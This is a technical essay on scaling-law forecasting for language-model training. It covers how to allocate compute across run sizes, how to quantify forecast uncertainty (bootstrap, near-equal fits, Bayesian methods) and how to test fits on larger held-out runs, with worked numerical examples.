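- An error at size j moves the forecast by its leverage h_j, and the errors never cancel. The quantity to minimise is therefore the sum of |h_j| × A_j × M_j^(−2/g_j).
- The effective number of hyperparameters is 2 at the small sizes and 1 at the large ones, as their tuning experiments suggested.

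At the best split, one more unit of compute reduces the error by the same amount at every size. Setting these reductions equal to a constant λ gives

M_j = [2|h_j|A_j / (g_j λ c_j)]^(g_j/(g_j+2))

The developer then chooses λ so that the runs use up the budget. The table applies this formula to four sizes, assuming the same spread of losses at each size and a budget equal to about 940 runs at the smallest.

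| Size | Cost of one run | Runs, target one step beyond | Share of budget | Runs, target four steps beyond | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 89 | 10% | 95 | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Under 1% | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 22% | 11 | 19% |
| 4 | 64 | 10 | 68% | 9 | 62% |

The smallest size gets the most runs because runs at that size take little compute, are hard to tune and sit at the end of the range. The largest size gets most of the compute but only about ten runs. Moving the target from 4 to 256 times the largest run's compute changes this allocation little, except at the second size.

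The single run at the second size is risky because its leverage is zero only if the floor is known. If the floor is fitted, using the same losses as before, raising that run's loss by 0.01 nats lowers the one-step forecast by about 0.01 nats. A small model trained with one random configuration could easily miss its best loss by 0.1 nats. Lourie and colleagues leave carrying out the procedure to future work, so the table is a reasonable but untested starting point. A developer who must fit the floor should tune every size properly, including the middle ones.

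### Choosing runs by experimental design

*Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses experimental design, the branch of statistics about choosing which measurements to make, to select training runs one at a time. The method starts with a few of the runs that need the least compute and fits the equation from 64 starting points. It keeps several of the fits, because fits that match these first runs equally well can predict different losses at the target. It then scores each remaining run by estimating how much knowing its loss would reduce the uncertainty at the target, and dividing that by the run's compute raised to the power 0.4. It picks the run with the highest score, adds its loss to the data and repeats.

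They tested the method on collections of runs, hiding each run's loss until the method chose that run. One collection was Farseer, with 404 candidate runs and seven larger runs as targets. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than using the targets' average loss for every target.

With 10% of the full budget, their method reached 0.93, compared with 0.79 for choosing runs at random and 0.68 for always choosing the run that needed the least compute. Fitting all 404 runs gave 0.91. An older method, V-optimal design, reached 0.92. It extends the leverage calculation to curved equations by approximating the curve with a straight line around one best fit. On these runs, most of the benefit therefore came from choosing runs to improve the prediction at the target, and keeping several fits instead of one added little.

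The same study compared the lower-compute and higher-compute halves of each collection. On Farseer, the higher-compute half gave an R² of 0.79 and the lower-compute half 0.51. Across all eight types of task, the higher-compute half averaged 0.61, the lower-compute half 0.32, and the chosen runs 0.79. Larger runs are more informative on average, but a mixture chosen for the target is better still. Li, Li and colleagues caution that their method may fail if the equation is badly wrong, especially if the trend changes abruptly beyond the small runs.

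A developer must also vary the ratio of tokens to parameters enough to separate the effects of model size and data. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, derived a check that uses only the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent β. The developer calculates k^(−β) for each ratio k. The variance of these numbers should be at least (1 + m)²/100, where m is the average of k^(−2β). If it is, the variance of the least certain combination of the coefficients A and B is at most about 100 times that of the most certain one, with the other coefficients fixed.

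With β = 0.28, ratios of 20 and 200 narrowly fail because their variance of 0.0105 is below the threshold of 0.0125. Ratios of 10 and 200 pass, with a variance of 0.0222 against a threshold of 0.0135. Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published designs and found that 13 failed, most by less than a factor of four. In experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, they compared designs restricted to fixed ratios with designs that varied size and data more freely. The freer designs predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of comparisons.

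Another way to save compute is to stop unpromising runs early. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) uses successive halving, which trains every model for a while, continues only the most promising ones and repeats. Small models improve faster at first, so one version chooses which models to keep by predicting their future loss. With 20 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method used 98.7% less compute than training them all fully, and the fitted law was close to the one from complete runs.

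This result matters less for a distant forecast. Schram and colleagues fitted a power law without a floor and compared it with another law of the same kind, not with the losses of larger models. At the largest saving, the best loss was still about 0.6 nats above what full training would have reached. Stopping runs that early removes the measurements closest to the floor, which are the most important ones for a distant forecast.

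### One more large run or more small ones

Suppose a developer has the original four runs and enough compute left for one more run with four times the compute of the largest. The table compares ways to spend about that much compute. It gives the typical forecast error for the target of 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs as a percentage of the error with no extra runs. Suppose also that the equation is correct and that the errors in the runs are random, independent and of the same typical size, measured as a percentage of reducible loss when the floor is known and in nats when it is fitted.

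| Extra runs | Error with a known floor | Error with a fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| One run, four times the largest | 65% | 49% |
| Four more at the largest size | 63% | 77% |
| 14 more, spread over all four sizes | 48% | 48% |
| 256 more at the smallest size | 75% | 95% |

When the floor has to be fitted, hundreds of extra runs at the smallest size barely reduce the error. One larger run halves it, as do 14 extra runs spread over the existing sizes. If the equation is slightly wrong, the larger run is better because it shortens the extrapolation, while repeating the existing sizes only measures the same misfit more precisely.

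The one large run may be badly tuned. If the fit includes that run and also estimates the floor, each 0.01 nats of excess loss in the run raises the forecast by about 0.025 nats. An excess of 0.02 nats would raise it by almost 0.05, equivalent to more than a threefold error in compute. Partly because of this risk, Choshen and colleagues recommend using more models as well as larger ones, although the models they studied varied much more than those in a carefully controlled series would.

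Trying a few configurations at the largest size greatly reduces the risk. When there is effectively one hyperparameter, by Lourie and colleagues' formula, the expected gap between the best of M random configurations and the optimum is 2/((M+1)(M+2)) of the range of losses near the optimum. That is 33% of the range for one configuration, 10% for three and 1.5% for ten. Settings carried over from well-tuned smaller models should start closer to the optimum than random ones.

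Spreading runs over the existing sizes is safer if the budget covers only one attempt at the larger size, but if it covers three, the larger size is usually the better choice because it also tests whether the trend continues. The developer should predict the larger model's loss from the smaller runs before adding it to the fit, and should decide the number of attempts in advance. Retraining only when the loss comes out above the curve would bias the result toward the forecast being tested.

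## Putting a range on the forecast

Suppose each measured loss in the previous section's four-run example has a typical error of 0.003 nats. The forecast for a run with 256 times the compute of the largest of the four is then uncertain by about 0.02 nats, mostly because the developer has to estimate the loss floor. Even this figure holds only if the equation is right, the fitting program found the best coefficients, and the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones.

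### What a bootstrap covers and misses

The bootstrap, which refits the equation to random resamples of the runs, covers only some of the uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | Does a bootstrap cover it? | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each measured loss | Two seeds give slightly different losses | Partly | Repeat a cheap run with several seeds |
| Estimated coefficients | Other runs would have given another exponent and floor | Yes, if the equation is right | Bootstrap the forecast |
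| Incomplete optimisation | The search stops before the minimum | No | Use a stricter stopping rule and more starting points |
| Choice of equation | The true curve bends where the fitted one doesn't | No | Fit several equations |
| Changed recipe at large scale | The large run has to repeat some of its data | No | Look at the errors of past forecasts |

*M3* (2026) fits the standard equation to 20 runs of a model of financial markets. It says that its bootstrap intervals assume the equation is correct and leave out differences between repeat runs, because it has only one run at each combination of size and data. The second caveat is slightly too strong, since seed noise adds to the scatter around the curve and resampling picks up some of that scatter. But with one run per combination, it is impossible to tell how much of the scatter is noise and how much comes from the equation fitting poorly.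 A bootstrap also leaves out the noise in the target run.

Incomplete optimisation can even make the interval narrower, as it did in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper.

The developer should record the forecast from each resample, not just the coefficients, because errors in the coefficients partly cancel. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, B has a standard error of 1,293 on an estimate of 2,085. By itself, that error would make Chinchilla's data penalty of 0.075 nats uncertain by 0.047. The real uncertainty is smaller because a resample with a higher B usually has a higher β, which lowers the penalty.

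### How the range grows with distance

Suppose the fit determines the reducible loss at the largest run, R₀, almost exactly. At X times the compute, the forecast is R₀ × X^(−γ), and its logarithm is ln R₀ − γ ln X. If the exponent γ has a standard error of s, then

standard error of the log forecast ≈ s × ln X

The uncertainty therefore grows with the logarithm of the extrapolation factor. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 for both α and β. If those errors were independent, γ would have a standard error of about 0.007. The reducible loss would then be uncertain by 1.6% at 10 times the compute, 3.2% at 100 times and 4.8% at 1,000 times. At 300 times, it would be uncertain by 4%, or about 0.006 nats for a model of Chinchilla's size.

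The level of the curve is uncertain as well. For a straight-line fit to K runs with independent errors of typical size σ in log reducible loss, the full formula is

(standard error)² = σ² × [1/K + (u* − ū)²/S_uu]

u* is the log compute of the target, ū is the average log compute of the runs, and S_uu measures the spread in log compute across the runs. Zhao and Ren plot a 90% band of this kind for simulated runs, and it widens steadily beyond the data. Their band assumes a known floor, and they note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the other coefficients.

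That addition is large. The table gives the standard error, in nats, of the curve predicted from the earlier four runs of 10¹⁹ to 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The calculation assumes an independent error of 0.003 nats in each loss and treats the effects of small errors as linear.

| Compute relative to the largest run | Floor known | Floor fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.0024 | 0.006 |
| 16 times | 0.0024 | 0.011 |
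| 64 times | 0.0023 | 0.016 |
| 256 times | 0.0022 | 0.020 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 |

If the loss floor is known, the uncertainty in nats hardly changes as compute grows, although it rises from 0.6% to 1.1% of the reducible loss because the reducible loss shrinks. If the floor is fitted, each further factor of 4 in compute adds about 0.0045 nats of uncertainty, and at 256 times the compute the uncertainty is 10% of the reducible loss.

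### A range for the curve and a range for one run

The standard errors in the table describe the position of the curve, which is the average loss that many repeats of the large run would have. The developer will train the model only once, and that run will have its own noise. A range for a single run therefore has to include both:

(standard error for one run)² = (standard error of the curve)² + (noise of one run)²

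If the large run is as noisy as the small ones and the floor is known, the standard error at 4 times the compute is 0.0038 nats for a single run and 0.0024 nats for the curve. With a fitted floor and 256 times the compute, both standard errors are about 0.020 nats. The difference between them matters most for short extrapolations from many runs, where the curve is well known and most of the error comes from noise in the new run.

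To turn a standard error into a 90% range, the developer multiplies it by 1.64 if the size of the noise is known. That gives 2.014 ± 0.033 nats for the distant target, equivalent to a factor of about 2.4 in compute on the high side and 2.8 on the low side. If the developer has to estimate the noise from the residuals, four runs and three coefficients leave one degree of freedom (runs minus coefficients), which raises the multiplier to 6.3 and the range to about ± 0.13 nats. Repeating a small run a few times to estimate the noise can therefore narrow the range a great deal without changing the forecast.

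### Why the floor is unstable

Collecting the data again shows this uncertainty directly. Lourie and colleagues fitted separate curves to independent samples, each based on 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. Each sample had its own random hyperparameter settings, so the differences between curves include the effect of luck in finding good settings. They don't include variation between seeds, because the seeds were the same throughout.

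The floors differ because a curve that falls quickly toward a high floor can almost match one that falls slowly toward a low floor across the range of the data, even when compute varies by a factor of 100 or more. Beyond that range, each curve approaches its own floor. Lourie and colleagues conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the measured losses begin to level off.

A forecast can be accurate at moderate distances even when the floor is uncertain. When Lourie and colleagues used all their runs, the typical error grew little with distance: it was 0.0033 bits per character at about 4 times the compute of the largest fitted models, 0.0050 at 16 times and 0.0045 at 64 times. In *M3*, the 95% bootstrap interval for the floor runs from 4.97 to 5.56, a width of about 11% of the estimate. Yet a fit to only the models of up to 366 million parameters predicted the loss of the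 largest model, which has 1.27 billion, with an average error of 0.53% and a maximum of 1.12%. This was a short extrapolation, because the largest model is only 3.5 times the size of the next one down.

### Near-equal fits

Fitting a scaling law once gives one set of coefficients, even when very different sets match the training runs almost equally well. In their October 2026 paper, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much the forecasts from such fits can differ.

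Their first example uses ten simulated losses, with 2% noise, at compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs. They fitted a power law with a floor twice, from different starting points. The two fit errors, measured by the usual Huber objective, differ by less than 0.12%, and both are within 1% of the best possible value. At 300 times the largest compute budget, however, reaching the same loss takes 74.6 times as much compute on one curve as on the other.

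Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. The simulated losses follow a power law with an exponent of 0.47 up to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 0.33 after that, with no floor. The fitted equation has no break, so it can only represent the change of slope as the start of a levelling off. The noise is also far higher than in carefully controlled language-model runs such as those of Videau and colleagues.

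A range of near-equal fits can also miss the true loss. In the example, all fits within 1% of the best predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, but the formula that generated the data gives 0.045. Even the lowest prediction is more than two and a half times the true value, because the fits differ only in the coefficients of one equation, and here that equation is wrong.

### The branch-and-bound search

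The usual fitting program tries many starting points and keeps the best result, but a better fit may still exist. Mlodozeniec and Frei's method can prove that none does by ruling out whole regions of possible coefficients at once.

It starts by rewriting the standard equation so that raising any coefficient raises the predicted loss of every run in the table. For the model-size term, with N_min as the smallest model in the table,

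A/N^α = c × r^s, where c = A/N_min^α, r = e^(−α) and s = ln(N/N_min)

Since s is never negative for a run in the table, a larger c or r either raises the predicted loss or leaves it unchanged. The data term works the same way, and E adds to the prediction.

The search then takes these steps:

1. Set a lowest and a highest value for each coefficient. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every fit under consideration.
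2. Predict each run's loss twice, with all coefficients at their lowest values and with all at their highest. Every fit in the box gives a prediction between these two.
3. If a measured loss lies outside its interval, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer end. Apply the Huber objective to these unavoidable errors to get a lower limit on the fit error of the whole box.
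4. Test some actual fits from the box and keep the best one found so far.
5. Discard the box if its lower limit is no better than that best fit. Otherwise, cut it in half along its widest side and repeat with both halves, always taking the box with the smallest lower limit next.
6. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest lower limit among the remaining boxes.

For example, suppose the equation has a single power-law term, and a box allows E between 1.6 and 1.8 and c between 1.0 and 1.1. The smallest run has s = 0, so its predicted loss is E + c, which lies between 2.6 and 2.9. If the measured loss is 3.0, every fit in the box is at least 3.3% too low for that run. If a miss of that size adds more error than the best fit found so far has in total, the program can discard the box without searching it further.

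A second version of the program finds the range of forecasts. To find the highest, it examines the boxes with the highest possible forecasts first, discards those whose fits are all too poor, and splits those that are still unclear. It stops when the box with the highest remaining forecast contains only fits within the tolerance plus a small margin. It finds the lowest forecast in the same way, starting with the boxes with the lowest possible forecasts. For the simulated example, the program ran both searches at 49 levels of compute, and each search took at most 45 seconds.

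The mathematical guarantee is that no fit in the starting box can have an error lower than the returned fit's by more than the tolerance, and that no near-equal fit in the box can give a forecast outside the reported range. It applies only to the chosen equation and objective, the starting box and the losses as measured. Mlodozeniec and Frei note that their analysis leaves out the randomness of the training runs. A second set of runs with new seeds would have its own best fit and range.

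### The four real tables

Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted the standard equation to four published sets of runs:

| Runs | Number fitted | Largest compute in the fit (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 81 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Apple's runs on the DCLM dataset | 149 | 3.8 × 10²² |

The usual procedure, run from 3,125 starting points, left fit errors 2 to 180% above the minimum. A denser grid of starting points usually improved the fit, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125.

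They then looked for other coefficients that fitted at least as well as the standard result and gave the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest compute. The two extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss, depending on the table.

This range reflects both incomplete optimisation and real ambiguity among good fits. When the standard fit is far above the minimum, many of the curves that fit at least as well would be rejected by a better search. A developer can exclude them by letting the optimiser finish. The real ambiguity is the range among fits close to the minimum, which Mlodozeniec and Frei could not certify for these tables. The search takes far longer with five coefficients than with three, and they did not have enough compute to reach the tolerances they needed. They found the extreme curves with an ordinary local search instead,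 so for the tolerance they used, the true ranges could be wider than reported but not narrower.

### An envelope is not a probability interval

The range of near-equal fits does not give a probability that the outcome will fall inside it. A fit at the edge of the tolerance counts as much as the best one, and the person running the search chooses the tolerance.

Suppose a developer fits an equation with p coefficients to n runs by least squares, with random errors of equal size. Standard statistics then gives an approximate 90% interval for the curve at one level of compute, which contains the forecasts of all fits whose squared error is at most a fraction t²/(n − p) above the minimum. Here t is the multiplier for a 90% range, about 1.9 for the simulated example and 1.7 for the real tables.

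| Data | Runs | Coefficients | Tolerance that matches a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated example | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| Delphi | 81 | 5 | 3.6% |
| Apple's runs | 149 | 5 | 1.9% |

The rule is exact only for linear equations, and the usual Huber objective behaves more like absolute errors, which have smaller matching tolerances, but the differences are still large enough to matter. For ten runs, a 1% tolerance is much stricter than a 90% interval, so a proper interval in the simulated example would be wider than the published band. For the real tables, a 2% excess corresponds roughly to a 90% interval, while a 180% excess includes fits that any ordinary statistical test would reject.

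### Why some forecasts are so accurate

One of the four tables comes from the Delphi models. Multiplying its largest compute by 300 gives 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, almost exactly the size of the run whose loss Marin had forecast to within 0.2%. In terms of compute, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to about 15% for a model of Chinchilla's size, while the fits that matched the same smaller runs almost equally well differed by a factor of at least 14.

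Part of the gap comes from the units. On Besiroglu and colleagues' curve at Chinchilla's budget, dividing the compute by 14 raises the loss by 0.09 nats, and multiplying it by 14 lowers the loss by 0.06. A 14-fold range in compute therefore corresponds to about 3 to 5% of total loss, and a 146-fold range to about 5 to 11%.

The tolerance may explain most of the rest. Suppose the range for a table of 81 runs is 4% of total loss from edge to edge. If the standard fit was 180% above the minimum, then by the rule above, the edges are about 12 standard errors from the centre. The standard error is therefore less than 0.2%, and a forecast as accurate as Marin's would be unsurprising. If the standard fit was only 2% above the minimum, the edges are about 1.2 standard errors from the centre, so the standard error is 1.6% and a forecast would come within 0.2% about one time in ten.

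One accurate forecast can't show which case is closer to the truth, but several would be strong evidence against the wider one. The five forecasts in *Predict before you train* had an average error of 0.26%. They all came from a single fit to particle-physics models, so they are not five independent tests. Even so, they suggest that a well-controlled set of runs can have a standard error well below 1% at around 100 times the compute. The near-equal fits show how wrong a developer could be after accepting any fit that looks good, so they don't measure the likely error of a careful forecast.

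### Bayesian ranges

A Bayesian method gives each possible curve a probability instead of treating all near-equal fits alike. It starts with a prior, which weights curves by how plausible they seem before seeing the data, and then gives more weight to those that match the measured losses. The forecast is a distribution of possible losses, from which a developer can read a 90% range.

The usual way to do this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many sets of coefficients in proportion to their probability. It still needs a fixed equation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing an equation in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They generated 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, some smooth, some with up to three breaks, and some that rise for a while before falling again. They added noise to each curve, hid the later part, and trained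 a neural network to predict the hidden part as a probability distribution. Given a new set of measurements, the network produces a forecast in one pass, without fitting.

They compared it with MCMC on real curves of loss or error against the amount of training data. The table shows results for language-model loss curves and for 192 training curves from Choshen and colleagues' collection. The score is the average log probability density that each method gave to the measured values, so higher is better. It penalises ranges that are too narrow or too wide.

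| Method | Error, language-model loss | Score | Error, Choshen's collection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, power law with a floor | 0.23% | 3.70 | 5.3% | 1.84 |
| MCMC, broken power law | 0.22% | 3.97 | 6.9% | 2.73 |
| Older network for training curves | 11.5% | 2.81 | 2.9% | 2.80 |
| Lee and colleagues' network | 0.13% | 3.74 | 2.7% | 2.79 |

The new network was the only method that did well on both groups. But on the smooth language-model curves, an ordinary fit of a power law with a floor had an even smaller error (0.10%), and MCMC with a broken power law had a better score. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that preparing the network for complicated shapes made its predictions worse.

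The prior also limits what the range can cover. Lee and colleagues never placed a break in the hidden part of a curve that was still falling where the visible part ended, because they considered such breaks too hard to predict. The network therefore learned to continue a falling curve smoothly, and its ranges don't account for a new break beyond the data. The network also uses a single measure of scale, so it cannot forecast the loss for a new combination of model size and data.

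*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses Bayesian sampling to build prediction intervals, but for benchmark scores instead of loss.

### Combining the sources

Independent random errors, such as those from the curve and the single run, combine by adding their squares. The gap between two equations can't be treated this way, because more runs would not average it out. A developer can instead calculate a separate range for each equation and fitting method that predicts larger held-out runs well, then report the lowest lower end and the highest upper end. The choice of equation and fitting method can matter as much as the statistical error. For a model of Chinchilla's size, changing the fitting objective or restoring the five outliers moved the forecast between 1.97 and 2.02 nats, even with the same equation and nearly all the same runs.

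A changed recipe is harder to allow for because, as Zhao and Ren point out, a new optimisation method or data distribution can change the curve itself, including its slope and floor. If the developer knows about the change in advance, a few small runs with the new recipe will show whether the loss shifts and whether the shift grows with scale. If the change comes during the large run, for example a lower learning rate after a loss spike, the original forecast no longer describes that run. The developer should then keep the original range on record and publish any revised forecast separately, with the date and the reason for the change.

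## Testing the fit on larger runs held back from it

A developer can test a forecasting method before paying for the large run by fitting it to smaller finished runs and predicting the losses of the largest ones. Recording a forecast before a run starts is a stricter test, but finished runs allow many tests with almost no extra compute. The held-out runs must be larger than the fitted ones because the target run will be too.

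### Why random cross-validation is misleading

Random cross-validation, the usual way to test a fitted curve, gives only weak evidence of how well the curve will predict a run with 100 times the compute. It repeatedly leaves out some of the runs and predicts them from the others. Most of the runs left out have both smaller and larger runs in the fit, so predicting them is interpolation.

In the earlier example of five runs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, the true losses follow a power law with a floor. If the developer fits a power law without a floor and predicts each run from the other four, the average error is only 0.3%. But at 1,000 times the compute of the largest run, the same equation's forecast is 14% too low.

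Real runs show a milder version of this. On Videau and colleagues' grid of runs, the coupled equation had an average error of 0.33% on runs held out at random and 0.70% on runs larger than the fit set in both model size and data. Random splits are even less informative if the table contains intermediate checkpoints, because checkpoints from the same run can fall on both sides of the split.

### How forecasting researchers test their methods

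Economists who forecast prices or output have the same problem, since they need to predict the future rather than a missing month in the past. They keep the data in order, fit the model to everything up to a date called the forecast origin, and compare its predictions with what came after. *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) reviews the choices in designing these tests.

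A test with a fixed origin splits the runs only once, so its result may depend on where the researcher put the split. With a rolling origin, the researcher moves the split forward and repeats the test, which gives several forecasts at each distance. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2021) recommend a rolling origin in their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*. They also advise making the test period at least as long as the longest forecast needed. For a scaling law, this means that a developer who wants to forecast loss at 100 times the compute of the largest run in the fit should test on held-back runs that are also about 100 times beyond the runs used to fit the curve.

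Tashman also discusses whether to re-estimate a model's coefficients each time the forecast origin moves. For a scaling law, re-estimation is necessary because a new run can change the forecast only by changing the coefficients.

A researcher who tries many splits and reports the best one can make a poor method look good. In *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, Inoue and Rossi (2011) deal with this by evaluating the forecasts for many amounts of fitted data and summarising all the results.

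Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that researchers who want to compare models, as opposed to forecasts, have methods that are simpler and more convincing than this kind of test and that use all the data. Holding back the larger runs does deprive the fit of the runs with the most leverage. But a comparison within the range of the data can't reveal an error that appears only beyond it, and that is the main danger in extrapolating a scaling law. After the test, a developer can refit the chosen equation to all the runs, so that the final forecast uses the ones held back.

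### The procedure for a scaling table

Scaling runs have no natural order in time, so the developer sorts them by compute instead:

1. Sort the runs by training compute, and keep all the checkpoints from one run together.
2. Choose the first cut-off. It should leave more runs below it than the equation has coefficients.
3. Fit the equation using only the runs at or below the cut-off. Decisions about outliers and short runs must also use only these runs.
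4. Predict the loss of every run above the cut-off, with a range for each.
5. Make the same predictions with a simple benchmark.
6. Move the cut-off up to the next level of compute, refit and repeat.
7. Record each error as the forecast minus the measured loss, keeping the sign, and group the errors by extrapolation factor.
8. Refit the chosen equation to all the runs to forecast the target.

Comparing the equation's forecasts with those of a simple benchmark shows whether its extra coefficients improve them. Exchange-rate forecasters often use the assumption that the rate will not change as their benchmark, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. For a scaling law, a reasonable choice is a straight line through the two largest fitted runs on a plot of the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute, which needs no fitting program.

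A run above the compute cut-off may have a much larger model than any fitted run but no more data, or the reverse, so the developer should also record how far each held-out run lies beyond the fitted runs in parameters and in tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, the developer can run a similar test by holding back all runs at some sparsity levels.

### A worked example

Suppose a table lists eight runs, each with four times the compute of the one before, from 10¹⁹ to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs. Their losses, invented for this example, are 2.930, 2.682, 2.493, 2.348, 2.229, 2.138, 2.071 and 2.013 nats. They follow Besiroglu and colleagues' curve for well-planned runs, with random errors of up to 0.003 nats.

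The developer first fits a power law with a floor to the first four runs by least squares, which gives an exponent of 0.194 and a floor of 1.879. This fit predicts losses of 2.237, 2.153, 2.088 and 2.039 for the other four runs, with errors of +0.008, +0.015, +0.017 and +0.026 nats. The developer then refits with the fifth run added, and again with the sixth. The table gives the signed errors in nats.

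| Compute relative to the largest fitted run | With a floor, 4 runs fitted | 5 runs | 6 runs | Straight line, 4 runs available | 5 runs | 6 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | +0.008 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.018 | −0.022 | −0.020 |
| 16 times | +0.015 | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.055 | −0.062 | −0.046 |
| 64 times | +0.017 | +0.006 | | −0.109 | −0.106 | |
| 256 times | +0.026 | | | −0.165 | | |

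The power law with a floor beats the straight line in every cell, and by more at longer distances. The straight line's errors are all negative and grow steadily with distance, because it has no floor. An average of absolute errors would hide this pattern.

In the first column, the errors of the curve with a floor are all positive, but this is weak evidence of bias because all four forecasts come from one fit. If that fit's floor is too high, all four forecasts are likely to be too high. After the developer adds more runs, the fitted floor falls to 1.833 and then 1.820, and the errors become small and mixed in sign.

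The distance is the same all along a row, so comparing the errors in a row shows what the extra runs contribute. Following one target as the cut-off rises is less informative, because the target also gets closer. The error for the eighth run falls from 0.026 to 0.006 and then 0.001, but the run also goes from 256 times the largest fitted compute to 16 times.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to benchmark accuracy, using a much larger table. They raised the cut-off in steps from 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and refitted each equation at every step. They counted a fit as a success if its average error above the cut-off was below 10%, then estimated the cut-off at which success became more likely than failure. This is a useful way to find how much compute a fit needs, although for loss the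 limit should be far below 10%. Raising the cut-off gives the fit more data and also brings the remaining targets closer, so the method mixes the two effects just described unless the errors are grouped by distance.

### Checking the ranges

A 90% range should contain the measured loss about nine times out of ten. Forecasters call the actual share its coverage.

For the four-run fit, the standard errors from the previous section give 90% ranges of about ±0.011, ±0.019, ±0.027 and ±0.033 nats at the four distances, including the noise of a single run. All four measured losses fall inside these ranges. If the developer had treated the fitted floor as exactly known, the ranges would have been only about ±0.006 nats, and all four losses would have fallen outside them.

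Neither result counts as four separate tests, because the forecasts share one set of coefficients. Moving the cut-off adds only a little independent information, since the later fits reuse the earlier runs. To measure coverage well, a developer needs many separate series of runs, such as different model families or datasets. If 20 independent forecasts had correct 90% ranges, there would be only about a 1% chance that 14 or fewer outcomes fell inside them, so a result that low would be strong evidence that the true coverage is below 90%. With five forecasts, ranges that contain the outcome only 70% of the time still have a 17% chance of containing all five.

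The developer can also generate hundreds of artificial tables by adding noise to the fitted curve, then run the whole procedure on each. This checks whether the ranges are calculated correctly, including the effect of an unknown floor, but not whether the equation is right.

Forecasters should report coverage separately for short and long extrapolations, because ranges that are too wide near the data and too narrow far from it can have the right coverage on average and still fail for the target. Width also matters, since a very wide range will nearly always contain the result but be useless for planning.

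### Two targets from five small runs

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) tested whether scaling laws fitted to very small models could predict the loss of much larger ones, including one trained on far more data than usual for its size. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web text datasets, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter.

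Their equation is the standard one with α and β set equal. If M is the number of tokens per parameter and η is half of α, it becomes

L(C,M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

For any fixed ratio M, this is a power law in compute with a floor. Changing the ratio moves the curve up or down but leaves the exponent the same. They checked this assumption on models trained on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter, and the exponents were nearly constant.

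They estimated the four coefficients from only five runs. Four runs used 20 tokens per parameter, with models of 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters. The fifth used 320 tokens per parameter, with another 11-million-parameter model. The five runs took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, or about 100 GPU-hours. The table shows the main results for models trained on one dataset, RedPajama, and tested on text from another, C4.

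| Target | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 900 billion | 640 | about 370 times | 0.7% |
| 6.9 billion parameters | 138 billion | 20 | about 280 times | 0.7% |

The predictions are accurate for a fit to so few runs. The first target has more than three times as many parameters as any fitted model and twice the highest fitted ratio. The published coefficients give predicted losses of about 2.54 and 2.46 nats, with a floor of 1.84. An error of 0.7% is 2.5 to 2.8% of the reducible loss, the part above that floor, and changing the compute by roughly 20% would change the loss by the same amount.

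The same method did much worse when the test text changed. For loss on RedPajama itself, the forecast for the 900-billion-token run was 15.4% too high. Gadre and colleagues suspect that a model trained on so much of RedPajama has probably seen near-duplicates of the test passages, which would make its loss lower than expected. Another possible cause is that only one small run in the fit had a ratio other than 20, which gave very little evidence about the effect of longer training. Errors were also often high when they trained models on English web text and tested them on computer code.

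The fit also failed for models trained on few tokens per parameter. It put the best ratio for RedPajama at about 7 tokens per parameter, but in the real runs, models with 5 tokens per parameter deviated from the trend, and those with 10 to 80 were all close to the best. All the fitted runs had at least 20 tokens per parameter, so the two successful forecasts provide no evidence about lower ratios.

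They did not choose the runs for the fit fully independently of the larger runs they were forecasting. They first trained 435 small models with different shapes and settings and kept the best ones at each level of compute. They then dropped a group with 5.2 × 10¹⁶ to 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs because its losses were below the trend, probably because those models had trained for more steps. From the rest they picked four configurations that followed the overall trend closely, and they checked that a curve through these also predicted models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. However, the later forecasts used other training data, and one used a very different ratio of tokens to parameters.

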